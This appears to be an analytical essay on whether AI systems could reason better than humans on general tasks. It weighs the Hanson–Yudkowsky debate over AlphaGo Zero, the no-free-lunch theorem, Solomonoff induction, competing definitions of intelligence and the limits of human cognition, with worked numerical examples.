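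Robin Hanson accepted that architecture can matter a great deal within one simple tool. But most software solves problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and programmers mainly struggle to manage that complexity. He expected broad intelligence to be similar. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) had already covered the likely complexity of AI systems and his doubts about a sudden takeoff. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that most of the value of what people learn at school or work, and of what companies know, lies in many specific tools, and little of it in the most general ones.

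The best rejoinder to Hanson's reply was that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a whole set of tools with one learned network. Earlier chess and Go programs were complicated combinations of the kind Hanson describes, with a lot of hand-written detail about the game, and the network did better without that detail. If the same thing happened in many other fields, there would be less need for complicated combinations.

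This answers the claim that AlphaGo Zero is just one more tool, but it still concerns only one kind of task. A reader who found Hanson's model more convincing said that each new method would also have to absorb the complications engineers had built around the last one, at higher and higher levels. Otherwise, AlphaGo Zero may show only that neural networks had become practical and that engineers had started with the simplest applications.

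Another reader objected that humans did not evolve separate modules for physics, chemistry and computer science, and that these abilities came together as by-products of others. A defender of Hanson's view replied that people can build a wardrobe without a special wardrobe-building tool, using saws and screwdrivers that each do one narrow job in many different projects. Human versatility therefore fits both views, since it could come from one general mechanism or from a good set of specialized ones.

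Hanson thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that already have broad abilities. The human brain is the obvious example, but it is hard to decide what to measure. Premise 4 is about designs, whereas an adult brain, like AlphaGo Zero's trained weights, is the result of development and learning. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 770 megabytes of data, and most of it has nothing specifically to do with intelligence. The genome therefore suggests a much simpler design than the adult brain does, although it needs a cell and a womb to put it to use.

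Hanson warned against judging the brain's design by what fills most of its volume. He told AI Impacts that a program of 100,000 lines may spend 90 per cent of its time on 100 of them. In a brain, where everything runs in parallel, the equivalent of those 100 lines would take up 90 per cent of the volume. A scientist could then understand nearly all of the tissue but very little of how the brain works as a whole.

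### Does the argument prove too much?

Yudkowsky wrote that the success of the first version of AlphaGo suggested that human intelligence was not very complicated and that current algorithms were touching on its foundations. Early in 2016, commenters in the discussion thread *[Link] AlphaGo* objected that this argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would also have led to conclusions that turned out to be false. One commenter replied that people could have said the same when programs beat the best players at draughts and chess, and searching through huge numbers of possibilities looked like the foundation of intelligence. Go players presumably use the same kind of brain as chess players, so Go should have needed only better engineering, but it needed different methods.

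Hanson recalled that researchers in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything, because it would have to be smart. He thinks they did not appreciate how varied other tasks are. He said that someone with long experience of AI looks at AlphaGo and lists the assumptions that simplified the problem.

As the objection shows, the fact that the same brain plays games and reasons generally does not mean that a machine that plays games is close to general reasoning. A commenter in the thread pointed out that a laptop uses the same circuits for a spreadsheet and a video game. Writing the spreadsheet program does not bring a programmer close to having written the game.

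But the failed predictions were mostly about how close people were to general intelligence. Chess programs' failure to develop into general reasoners is therefore some evidence against the claim that people can build better-than-human general reasoners, but hardly any against the claim that such systems could exist.

AlphaZero's design also carries over to other tasks much better than the designs of earlier programs. Its developers more or less gave it the rules of shogi and let it train until it could beat a champion, which would not have worked with Deep Blue. Generalising from Deep Blue means assuming that people can write down the relevant knowledge for every field, whereas generalising from AlphaZero means assuming that other fields offer enough practice and a clear enough score for a program to find the knowledge itself. The second assumption may also be false, but it relies much less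 on human experts.

However, draughts, chess, shogi and Go are hardly different as types of task, since all are two-player games with no hidden information and no chance. For this reason, one contributor to *[Link] AlphaGo* called the program a big deal for Go but not a very big one for general AI. Another contrasted Go with the United States economy, which changes so much that data from the 1950s may be of little use for understanding it today. This limits how much relevant data anyone can collect about the economy, whereas a Go position from the 1950s is still a good training example.

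The objection therefore works against anyone who argues only that a machine has won a game that takes intelligence, but it is weaker if they can add that the winning method had almost no knowledge of the game. The new case would differ much more clearly from the old ones if the same method also succeeded at tasks without the convenient features of board games.

### How much one victory should change an opinion

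Some invented numbers show how two people can agree on what AlphaGo Zero did and disagree about its importance. Take two hypotheses:

- *Simple*: one simple architecture, with enough training, suffices for general reasoning.
- *Complex*: general reasoning requires a complicated combination of many specialised parts.

Let E be the event that a simple self-taught program passes the best humans at Go by the end of 2017. Bayes' rule says

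odds of Simple after E = odds of Simple before E × P(E | Simple) / P(E | Complex).

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. The table starts from even odds, with probabilities made up for illustration.

| Reading of the result | P(E given Simple) | P(E given Complex) | Ratio | Probability of Simple afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 86% |
| Moderate evidence | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 67% |
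| One more tool | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 53% |

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about P(E given Complex). Hanson has reason to put this probability high, because even if broad ability needs many parts, some single parts would still be excellent, as sorting and regression show. Yudkowsky has reason to put it low, because he thinks that if accumulated knowledge mattered so much, no program should have played better without it.

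A result can be very surprising without being strong evidence. Yudkowsky admits that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress. But if E had a probability of 0.06 under Simple and 0.03 under Complex, the likelihood ratio would be 2, the same as with 0.60 and 0.30.

Others doubt that the result was so surprising. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that Yudkowsky was still overestimating the size of the jump. He asked whether the arrival of neural networks would even stand out on a graph of chess engines' strength over time. Hanson mentioned an analysis in which AlphaGo was ahead of the trend by date but on trend once the analyst accounted for each program's computing power. If more computing power explains most of the jump, E was fairly likely under both hypotheses and the ratio is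 close to 1.

Hanson also argued that years without a similar advance should count as evidence. He compared AlphaGo Zero to a large terrorist attack, which is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent or more harmful. Every day without one is weak evidence of the opposite, and a large attack will happen now and then even if nothing has changed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a breakthrough this impressive has a 20 per cent chance of happening in any year under Simple and a 10 per cent chance under Complex. A year with a breakthrough then has a ratio of 2, and a year without one has a ratio of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. One breakthrough and six years without one give 2 × 0.89⁶, which is about 1, so after seven years the odds are almost unchanged. Anyone who thinks AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence has to believe that it differs in kind from the impressive programs that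 even a Complex world would produce every few years.

Simple is also distinct from both the existence claim and the reachability claim. A complicated machine might reason better than people too. Suppose the existence claim has a probability of 95 per cent under Simple and 70 per cent under Complex. If success at Go raises the chance of Simple from 50 to 67 per cent, the chance of the existence claim rises only from about 83 to 87 per cent. Suppose the reachability claim has a probability of 80 per cent under Simple and 30 per cent under Complex, because a simple design should be easier to find. Its chance then rises from 55 to 63 per cent. With these numbers, success at Go is better evidence about how hard a general reasoner is to find than about whether one is possible.

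### Why several games count for little more than one

If AlphaZero's victories at chess and shogi were two more independent pieces of evidence of the same weight, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the three victories together would multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Someone who began at even odds would then end at 89 per cent.

This is wrong because the results are not independent. The ratio for chess should compare the probability of success at chess, given success at Go, under the two hypotheses. Once the method has worked for Go, it will probably work for chess whether or not it could lead to general reasoning. Suppose the probability is 0.95 under Simple and 0.90 under Complex, a ratio of 1.06. For shogi, given success at both other games, suppose the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.96, a ratio of 1.02. The combined ratio is then 2 × 1.06 × 1.02, or about 2.2, which raises a probability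 of 50 per cent to 68 per cent, about one percentage point more than Go alone would.

The systems that play these games share a training method, a developer and a supply of computing power, and the games all have the convenient features of board games. A weakness that doesn't show up in one game may therefore not show up in any of them.

The comments under Yudkowsky's essay give some idea of how predictable the chess result was. One commenter, Zvi, wrote in October 2017 that the method should work for chess with almost no changes and that it would be no surprise if it crushed the best programs. Another, gjm, was doubtful because counting the pieces in chess is a quick and fairly reliable way to judge who is ahead, so a slow neural network might not be worth the time it takes. The most successful neural-network chess program gjm knew of, Giraffe, was much weaker than ordinary engines. AlphaZero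 settled the question less than two months later by beating Stockfish in a match.

Since informed people disagreed, the chess victory did provide information. But gjm's doubts were about chess, and the victory showed that the method could handle small boards and sharp tactics. It may not even have shown that the network was better than conventional search. By gjm's rough estimate, AlphaZero's chips had about 5,000 times as much raw processing power as Stockfish's machine. At a guessed 20 rating points for every doubling of speed, the same power would have added about 240 points to Stockfish's rating, which corresponds to an expected score of 80 per cent. AlphaZero scored 64 per cent, with 28 wins and 72 draws. The calculation treats operations on very different chips as interchangeable, so it shows only that hardware could explain much of the margin.

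A result is more independent if the new task lacks something that the earlier tasks had in common. Zvi asked, for instance, whether the method could learn poker, where players hide their cards, without picking up habits that an opponent could exploit. Failures count too, so someone who counts chess and shogi as evidence for Simple should also count AlphaZero's trouble with Nim as evidence against it.

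### What each side said would change its mind

Hanson told AI Impacts that the most obvious way to change his mind would be to show him single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. As an AI researcher, he had noticed that papers often presented a diagram of a system's architecture as their main idea, while the good systems seemed to be good because someone had worked hard on the details. He suggested an experiment in which teams build systems with different architectures and put different amounts of effort into each. A 10 per cent improvement from a better architecture would be worth having but would not change his mind. If a better architecture made a system 10 or 100 times better, one team could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else.

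He would also be influenced by evidence of an important architectural difference between the brains of humans and other primates. From his reading, he believes that their architecture is much the same, and that humans became modestly better at watching others, imitating them and controlling fine movements, which was enough for culture to accumulate. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, found support for this in Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. By McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most kinds of intelligence test and outperform them only at social learning.

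Yudkowsky mostly asked for an argument. In his reply to Chollet, he said that anyone who thinks general reasoning is a special case has to explain why, given that the corresponding claims about chess and Go were false. In October he had already written down one possible explanation, that the world might contain many facts that are very hard to learn, even for a machine that gets through centuries of human Go in three days. People would have gathered these facts over centuries and could learn them from one another, but machines would be unable to absorb them quickly. He called this assumption "world-wrecking" because he thought the world would end if it was false, and he wanted people to look out for evidence against it. Evidence for it would count against his view, but he did not say how much it would take.

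In their original debate in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary company that claims its tools will let it take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance, and Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. No board-game program comes near that standard, but the claim that a company could suddenly take over most industries is also much stronger than the claim that a better reasoner can exist.

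The reader who found Hanson's model more convincing said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if scientists came to agree that the brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems built up a long record of becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. He thought AlphaGo Zero might belong to such a record but was weak evidence as a single example. Another reader counted it as the third or fourth example, because image recognition and Atari programs had already succeeded with the same techniques.

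## Whether reasoning can be general, and whether humans are near its limit

In the essay that Yudkowsky was answering, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a mathematical theorem rules out general problem-solvers, which would be a reason to treat general reasoning as a special case. If he was right, premise 3 is wrong to claim that general reasoning can be achieved by methods with little built-in knowledge. Premise 3 also claims that humans are not near the limit, which would be false if people already reasoned about as well as anything could.

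### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the theorem for search algorithms, which look for a good candidate, such as a short delivery route, by trying one candidate after another. They take a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of values. A problem is a function f that gives every candidate a value, so there are |Y|^|X| possible problems. An algorithm is a rule that picks the next untried candidate on the basis of the candidates tried so far and their values. Only the sequence of values it finds, d, counts towards its performance. Computing time doesn't count, and neither do repeated tries. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of tries m and any sequence d,

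Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over all possible problems f, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a finds exactly the values d in its first m tries on f. It follows that every algorithm has the same average performance over all problems, by any measure that depends only on the values found. This includes an algorithm that picks candidates at random.

If each of three candidates, A, B and C, has the value 0 or 1, there are 2³ = 8 possible problems. In the problem labelled 011, for example, A is 0 and B and C are 1. The aim is to find a 1. A *fixed* rule tries A, B and C in that order. An *adaptive* rule starts with B. If B is 1, it tries C and then A; if B is 0, it tries A and then C.

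| Problem | Fixed rule finds | Tries until a 1 | Adaptive rule finds | Tries until a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0, 0 | never | 0, 0, 0 | never |
| 001 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 010 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 101 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

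Each rule finds each of the eight possible sequences exactly once, as the theorem requires. The adaptive rule is faster on 010 and 011 and slower on 100 and 101, so the averages are equal. Adapting doesn't help because the values already found carry no information about the others. If B is 1, for example, the problem must be 010, 011, 110 or 111, and C is 1 in two of those four.

Now suppose that values never fall from A to C, which leaves only 000, 001, 011 and 111. A rule that starts with C finds a 1 on its first try whenever there is one, while the fixed rule needs three tries on 001. But if values never rose, starting with C would be a bad choice. Wolpert (2020) stresses this point in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. The uniform average over all problems is a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world, but the fact that real problems are not uniformly distributed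 doesn't justify any particular algorithm without an assumption about which problems are common.

Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling a problem's values among the candidates always gives another problem in the set. For example, the set {001, 010, 100} is closed, but the set of problems whose values never fall is not, because shuffling 001 can give 010.

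Closed sets are rare: only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of the eight problems are closed, and the share becomes negligible as the number of candidates grows. Their rarity alone is weak evidence about real problems, as McDermott (2019) argues in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, because nobody draws real problems at random from all possible sets. Checking particular kinds of problem is more useful. Igel, Toussaint and others have shown that the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is not closed under permutation, so an algorithm can do better than random search on it.

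### Chollet's argument and the replies

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, which MIRI quotes at length, that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence. He based this on the "no free lunch" theorem, which he summarised as "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He added that all known intelligent systems are highly specialised: Go programs in Go, octopuses in being octopuses and humans in being human.

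In his blog post *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and wrote that citing it "to claim anything useful about the limits of AI, is not a promising sign". He still found some valuable criticisms in the essay, but thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the near-certainty of Ray Kurzweil, a well-known AI optimist.

Yudkowsky replied that a general reasoner doesn't need to do well on all possible problems, because only some of them occur in the real world. People can work on the Moon, although they didn't evolve to do so, because learning from past experience works there as it does on Earth. They would fail in a universe where the next measurement of an electron's charge had nothing to do with earlier ones, but so would any other reasoner. According to McDermott, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter went further and called the theorem a "myth" with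 little practical importance, since nobody cares about finding the highest point in white noise.

If the theorem counted against general reasoning, it would also count against science. Wolpert considers two scientists choosing between prediction methods. One uses *cross-validation*, picking the method that best predicts data held back from it. The other picks the method that predicts those data worst. On average over all possible worlds, the two scientists do equally well on new data. Wolpert regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, and he can't imagine a scientist who would prefer the opposite. People who trust cross-validation assume that the world is regular in some way, and a machine may rely on the same assumption.

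Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, suggests that an AI could also avoid the theorem by choosing among many algorithms. But a rule for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, as Wolpert's two scientists illustrate. Every reasoner is subject to the theorem and has to make assumptions that suit its world, but those assumptions can be broad enough to cover a great many tasks.

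Chollet had moved close to this position by 2019. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that the tasks that matter in our universe don't fit the theorem's uniform distribution, because the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment. Chollet still held that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. He no longer took the theorem to rule out every kind of generality, but saw it as a reason to ask how wide a range of tasks a reasoner covers.

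### Coin sequences and the range of patterns

Yudkowsky used sequences of heads and tails to show how one reasoner can be more general than another in a world with regularities. Four predictors give a probability for the next toss:

- The *fixed guess* always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent.
- *Laplace's rule* gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6.
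- An *attentive human* counts heads and tails but also looks for patterns.
- *Solomonoff induction* considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far and gives more weight to shorter programs.

A standard score for a prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. A 50–50 guess scores 1 bit, and lower scores are better. The table gives the long-run average score per toss. The human figures are rough and assume that the person doesn't recognise the digits of π.

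| Sequence | Fixed guess | Laplace's rule | Attentive human | Solomonoff induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 0.84 | 0.84 | about 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | 1.79 | 0.37 | about 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | 1.41 | 0.92 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Binary digits of π | 1.17 | 1.00 | about 1 | near 0 |
| Fair coin | 1.17 | 1.00 | about 1 | 1.00 |

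Each predictor does well on a wider range of sequences than the one to its left. Here, the added generality makes predictions only slightly worse. If 146 of 200 tosses are heads, the fixed guess has a total loss of about 168 bits and Laplace's rule about 172, although Laplace's rule starts with no information about the coin's bias.

The no-free-lunch result still holds. Averaged over all possible sequences, no predictor beats one that always assigns 50–50 odds. But a predictor that gave every sequence equal probability would still assign 50–50 odds to the next flip after a thousand heads in a row. Yudkowsky's ordering depends on patterns in the world continuing more often than they break, which they plainly do.

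This is a good answer to the claim that generality makes no sense. It is weaker support for premise 3 because all the sequences are simple. Laplace's rule can be written in one line, but nobody knows how to write down what the human does.

### Why an incomputable ideal is not a design

Solomonoff induction gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2^−L. Suppose only two programs fit the data, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets 2³ = 8 times as much weight. If it predicts heads and the longer one predicts tails, the probability of heads is 8/9. When new data contradict a program, its weight drops to zero. If some short program generates the sequence, the method soon relies almost entirely on programs that predict it correctly.

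No computer can carry this out exactly. It would have to identify which of infinitely many programs will eventually produce the observed sequence, and some programs run for ever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs will stop.

Approximations are possible, but the computation they require grows quickly. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of exactly 100 bits, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to test them all. A program that described English grammar or the behaviour of a cell would be far longer than 100 bits.

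The claim that better-than-human general reasoning systems can be built requires an architecture that a physical machine could run. Solomonoff induction and other ideals that need unlimited computation therefore don't establish it. Solomonoff induction does show that logic alone doesn't limit reasoning to the human level. Physics or the amount of computation required could still impose such a limit, so evidence for one would have to come from there.

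### Two measures of a "better" reasoner

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure for an agent a is

Υ(a) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(a, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and V(a, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simpler environments get more weight, as shorter programs do in Solomonoff induction.

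If there are just three environments, and their shortest programs have 3, 5 and 10 bits, their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns 0.9, 0.2 and 0 in them scores 0.119, while a broader agent that earns 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.125. The broader agent is better by this measure, although it does worse in the simplest environment. Its success in the most complex one adds less than 0.0005 to its score.

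On this view, a better reasoner gets more reward over the weighted range of environments, whether it learns quickly or had the answers built in. No one can compute the exact score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment. The agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's AIXI, plans using a version of Solomonoff induction and is also incomputable.

In 2019, Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a given standard at chess after a thousand games while the other takes ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

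The same machine can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Yampolskiy suggests that if engineers combined the translation programs, game players and other narrow systems of 2020 into one agent, it would outperform any individual person on average across all possible problems. This is somewhat plausible if only results count. By Chollet's definition, the agent might not be intelligent at all, because its parts would already have their skills and might be unable to learn a new one. AlphaGo Zero, which learned little from each game, also does much better on results than on efficiency.

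Premise 4 is closer to Chollet's definition because it concerns unfamiliar tasks and includes learning on the spot. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet wrote that there is no prior reason to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound, and that people may build systems that generalise better or work over a broader range. Chollet, one of the best-known critics of "general" intelligence, therefore accepts the other half of premise 3.

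### The argument for specialisation

LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, has argued for years that human intelligence is specialised. Yampolskiy reports a 2019 thought experiment in which LeCun imagines cutting the optic nerve's roughly one million fibres and reconnecting them in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information as before. LeCun is sure that even an infant would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image.

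Neural networks show the same trade-off. A network that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer learns scrambled images as well as normal ones, because nothing in its design depends on which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network usually learns normal images with much less data, but scrambling removes its advantage. LeCun's example shows that human vision relies on an assumption about the world. It provides little evidence about deliberate reasoning, which might allow the same person to work out that the fibres had been scrambled and build a device to unscramble them.

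LeCun developed the argument with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in a 2026 paper. They argue that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots. They also argue that AI should specialise, because a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Training on several tasks at once can make a network worse at some of them, and large models that send each query to a specialised part of the network already achieve breadth through specialisation. The paper's main example of success is AlphaFold, which was designed solely to predict the shapes of proteins.

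Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected LeCun's view in a post on X in December 2025, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, which means doing well in every computable environment. Hassabis argued that brains are "extremely general" because, like a Turing machine, they can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time and memory, and that under real constraints they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

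Neither side's main argument separates good reasoners from bad ones. Being able to compute anything computable with unlimited memory is a very low standard, since a 1980s home computer would meet it. The other argument, that humans can represent only a tiny share of all possible functions, applies to every finite reasoner, including an octopus and anything that might outperform humans. There are 2^1,024 ways, or about 10³⁰⁸, to assign a yes or no to every string of ten bits, and the number for a million nerve fibres is vastly larger. A machine with B bits of memory has only 2^B possible states, so it can represent only a negligible share of the functions on inputs that large.

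The energy argument assumes that each task has to be learned separately. Suppose a specialist needs 10 units of training per task, while a generalist needs 200 units to learn skills that all the tasks share, such as reading and arithmetic, and then 2 units per task. The generalist needs less training in total once there are more than 25 tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. How much the tasks people care about have in common therefore has to be determined empirically and can't be derived from the theorem.

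The paper's goal is also close to the existence claim. It proposes *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything they can do and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. It measures progress by how fast the system learns, and it presents the goal as potentially achievable. According to the paper, such a system will probably need many different models and a learned model of the world, and no single architecture is likely to suffice. But a design that combined many specialised parts would still satisfy premise 4 if the whole learned unfamiliar tasks better than people do. The disagreement is mainly about the word "general" and how to build such a system.

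### Tasks with and without headroom

*Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Some tasks have none, such as noughts and crosses, which people can play perfectly (AI Impacts, 2022). In others, such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number, people already get most of the available value. A machine could still do these tasks faster or more cheaply.

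Better reasoning can't improve predictions of purely random events either. The best prediction for a fair coin is 50–50, and Solomonoff induction can't improve on it. In chaotic systems, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would allow about ten more doublings, which would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days. Measuring them a million times more precisely would extend it by about 40. A forecaster with perfect reasoning would face the same limit, because the measurements don't contain the information needed to predict further ahead.

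There is much more room to improve on human performance in tasks that strain human memory or habits of thought. Chollet's examples, quoted by Yampolskiy, include multiplying ten-digit numbers, planning more than a few years ahead and handling shapes in four or more dimensions. The most telling example involves finding routes through a set of points. People are good at finding short routes, but when they are asked for the longest route instead, their performance drops sharply, below that of a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited point. The instructions differ by one word, so the failure suggests that people's skill at short routes depends on something narrower than a general ability to reason about routes.

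History also suggests that there is room to improve on human solutions. Yudkowsky points out that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a good way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. The solutions open to humans then were far from the best possible, and there is little reason to think that this has changed. But people in 1517 had essentially the same brains as people today, and the improvement since then came from accumulated knowledge, so it doesn't show that a better reasoner would have found the answer much sooner.

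### Speed, memory, errors and size

Machines are free of several constraints on the brain. AI Impacts quotes Joseph Carlsmith's summary of arguments in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at some hundreds of metres a second, while light travels at 300 million, about a million times faster.

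These ratios compare components, and a program may need many processor cycles to do what a brain does with one round of neurons firing. But even a modest gain in overall speed would matter. A system that reasoned exactly like a good researcher, but a thousand times faster, would do a year's work of 2,000 hours in two hours. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agrees with parts of Chollet's essay, accepts that a simulated population of average humans would speed up science if it were larger and ran faster. Speed helps less if the reasoner has the wrong idea, as KataGo's losses to the ring attack showed.

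Memory is a clearer advantage on tasks that people have to do in their heads. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 single-digit products, which hardly anyone can keep track of mentally, though most adults could do it with pencil and paper. A fair test of premise 4 gives both sides the same tools, so some of the machine's advantage in memory would disappear. The advantage would remain wherever a person has to notice a connection between things written on different pages.

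Small differences in reliability at each step make a large difference to whether a long argument succeeds. If each step is right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A reasoner that is right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without error in 37 per cent of cases, and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time does so in 90 per cent. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same formula to argue against language models that produce text one piece at a time, since their errors also accumulate. The formula assumes that nobody catches mistakes. A reasoner that found and corrected nine out of ten of its errors would raise its reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent per step.

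Another way to reduce errors is to copy a machine and take the majority answer. If three reasoners are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, and even separately trained Go programs shared the weakness to rings, so three people with different training may gain more from voting than three copies of one program.

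Size is the least certain advantage. Carlsmith notes in his summary that the skull and the body's energy supply limit the brain, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. But whales have larger brains than humans and don't reason better, so a larger machine helps only if its design can use the extra parts.

AI Impacts concludes that much better performance seems possible on a wide range of tasks, but adds that it has not seen a careful accounting. For reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, nobody knows what the best possible performance would be. These separate advantages and the known human failures make a strong case against a ceiling at the human level, because a ceiling would have to exist despite all of them.

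### What differences between people can show

Yudkowsky argues that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. If so, a machine that reached the average human level might pass Einstein soon afterwards. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, contrasts this argument with data collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best, which makes the human range look wide.

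Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations keep entering the population and make some people's brains work less well than others'. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Differences between people may therefore be weak evidence of how hard it is to build something better than the best of them.

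Alexander also considers that human brains may be built for other purposes and play chess very inefficiently. He compares this to a child whose powerful computer runs only Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. The calculator is slow even if the computer is fast. If reasoning in the brain works like this, a machine with no more computing power than a brain could reason much better by using its power directly. Alexander sees a difficulty with this explanation, which is that driving uses the brain's native abilities to recognise objects and coordinate movement, yet self-driving cars still seemed to him to have been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

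Brain size doesn't settle whether the range of human intelligence is narrow or wide. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500. The men's brains therefore differed by up to 450 cubic centimetres, not much less than the 550 between the smallest of them and the largest chimpanzee brain. Alexander treats brain size as a very weak proxy for intelligence, since most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

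Even a wide range of human intelligence would not limit how intelligent a mind could be. Alexander mentions physicist Stephen Hsu's calculation that genetic engineering could in principle produce people 100 standard deviations above average in intelligence. To see how such a number can arise, suppose 10,000 genes each add one point or nothing, with equal chances. The average person has 5,000 points, and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × ¼) = 50. Someone with every favourable variant would have 10,000 points, which is 100 standard deviations above average, while the highest scorer among eight billion people would be only a little over six standard deviations above. This model assumes that the benefits keep adding up far beyond the observed range, and they very probably don't. But the best human alive would be near the limit only if the benefits stopped adding up almost immediately above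 that person's level.

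## Whether the size of the search space makes a better architecture likely

Even if physics allows a much better reasoner than a human, people still have to find a design for one. Three arguments start from the range of possible designs, or from how humans came to exist, and conclude that a better design is likely:

- The *counting version*: there are so many possible designs that the human brain is unlikely to be the best of them.
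- The *evolutionary version*: a blind process found human intelligence, so a directed search should do as well or better.
- The *threshold version*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: humans are probably near the minimum intelligence needed for a technological civilisation, because the first species to reach that minimum built one.

The counting and threshold versions support the existence claim. The evolutionary version is mainly about reachability.

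### What the number of designs shows

The number of possible architectures is enormous. A network with 30 layers and ten options for each layer allows 10³⁰ designs. If the human brain were a random pick from that many designs, its chance of being the best would be one in 10³⁰.

The brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so it is nothing like a random draw from the possible designs. Showing that it isn't the best design would also not be enough. If it were the second-best of 10³⁰ designs, there might be almost nothing to gain by replacing it. The claim that a better architecture exists requires a design that is noticeably better on unfamiliar tasks.

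If there is a ceiling on performance, having more possible designs doesn't remove it. Infinitely many programs can sort a list by comparing items, but none can be guaranteed to sort a million names in fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons. The reasons to doubt that reasoning has a ceiling at the human level are known human weaknesses and the physical advantages of machines. The number of possible designs adds little to those reasons.

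A large number of possible designs doesn't show that good ones are common. AI Impacts mentions hash functions, which turn any file into a short string in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. Infinitely many files probably produce any given 256-bit string, but finding one takes something like 10⁷⁷ tries.

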